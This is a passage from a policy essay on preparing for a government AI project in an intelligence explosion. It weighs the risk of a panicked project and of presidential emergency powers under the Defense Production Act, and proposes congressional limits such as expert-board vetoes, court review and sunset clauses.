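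Supporters can reply that a government without plans may still start a project, but in a panic, with whatever powers and people it can find. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a panicked project is. That likelihood is easy to exaggerate, since the government got through the alarms of 2026 without starting one.

The objection about emergency powers is harder to answer. A president could use powers meant for an intelligence explosion to punish a company or take control of a technology that helps him stay in office. But he already has some of those powers, as the June order against Anthropic's models showed. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice.

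Careful preparation could narrow these powers. Congress could require independent evidence before a president uses them, give the expert board a veto, let the courts review the decision quickly, and make the authority expire after a few months unless both chambers renew it. A frightened Congress might renew it anyway, and a president might ignore the board. But today's laws contain no such limits for AI, so leaving them alone doesn't protect anyone. By contrast, a state-owned data center and staff with security clearances would give a president means he doesn't have now, and they would still be there after the legal authority expired.
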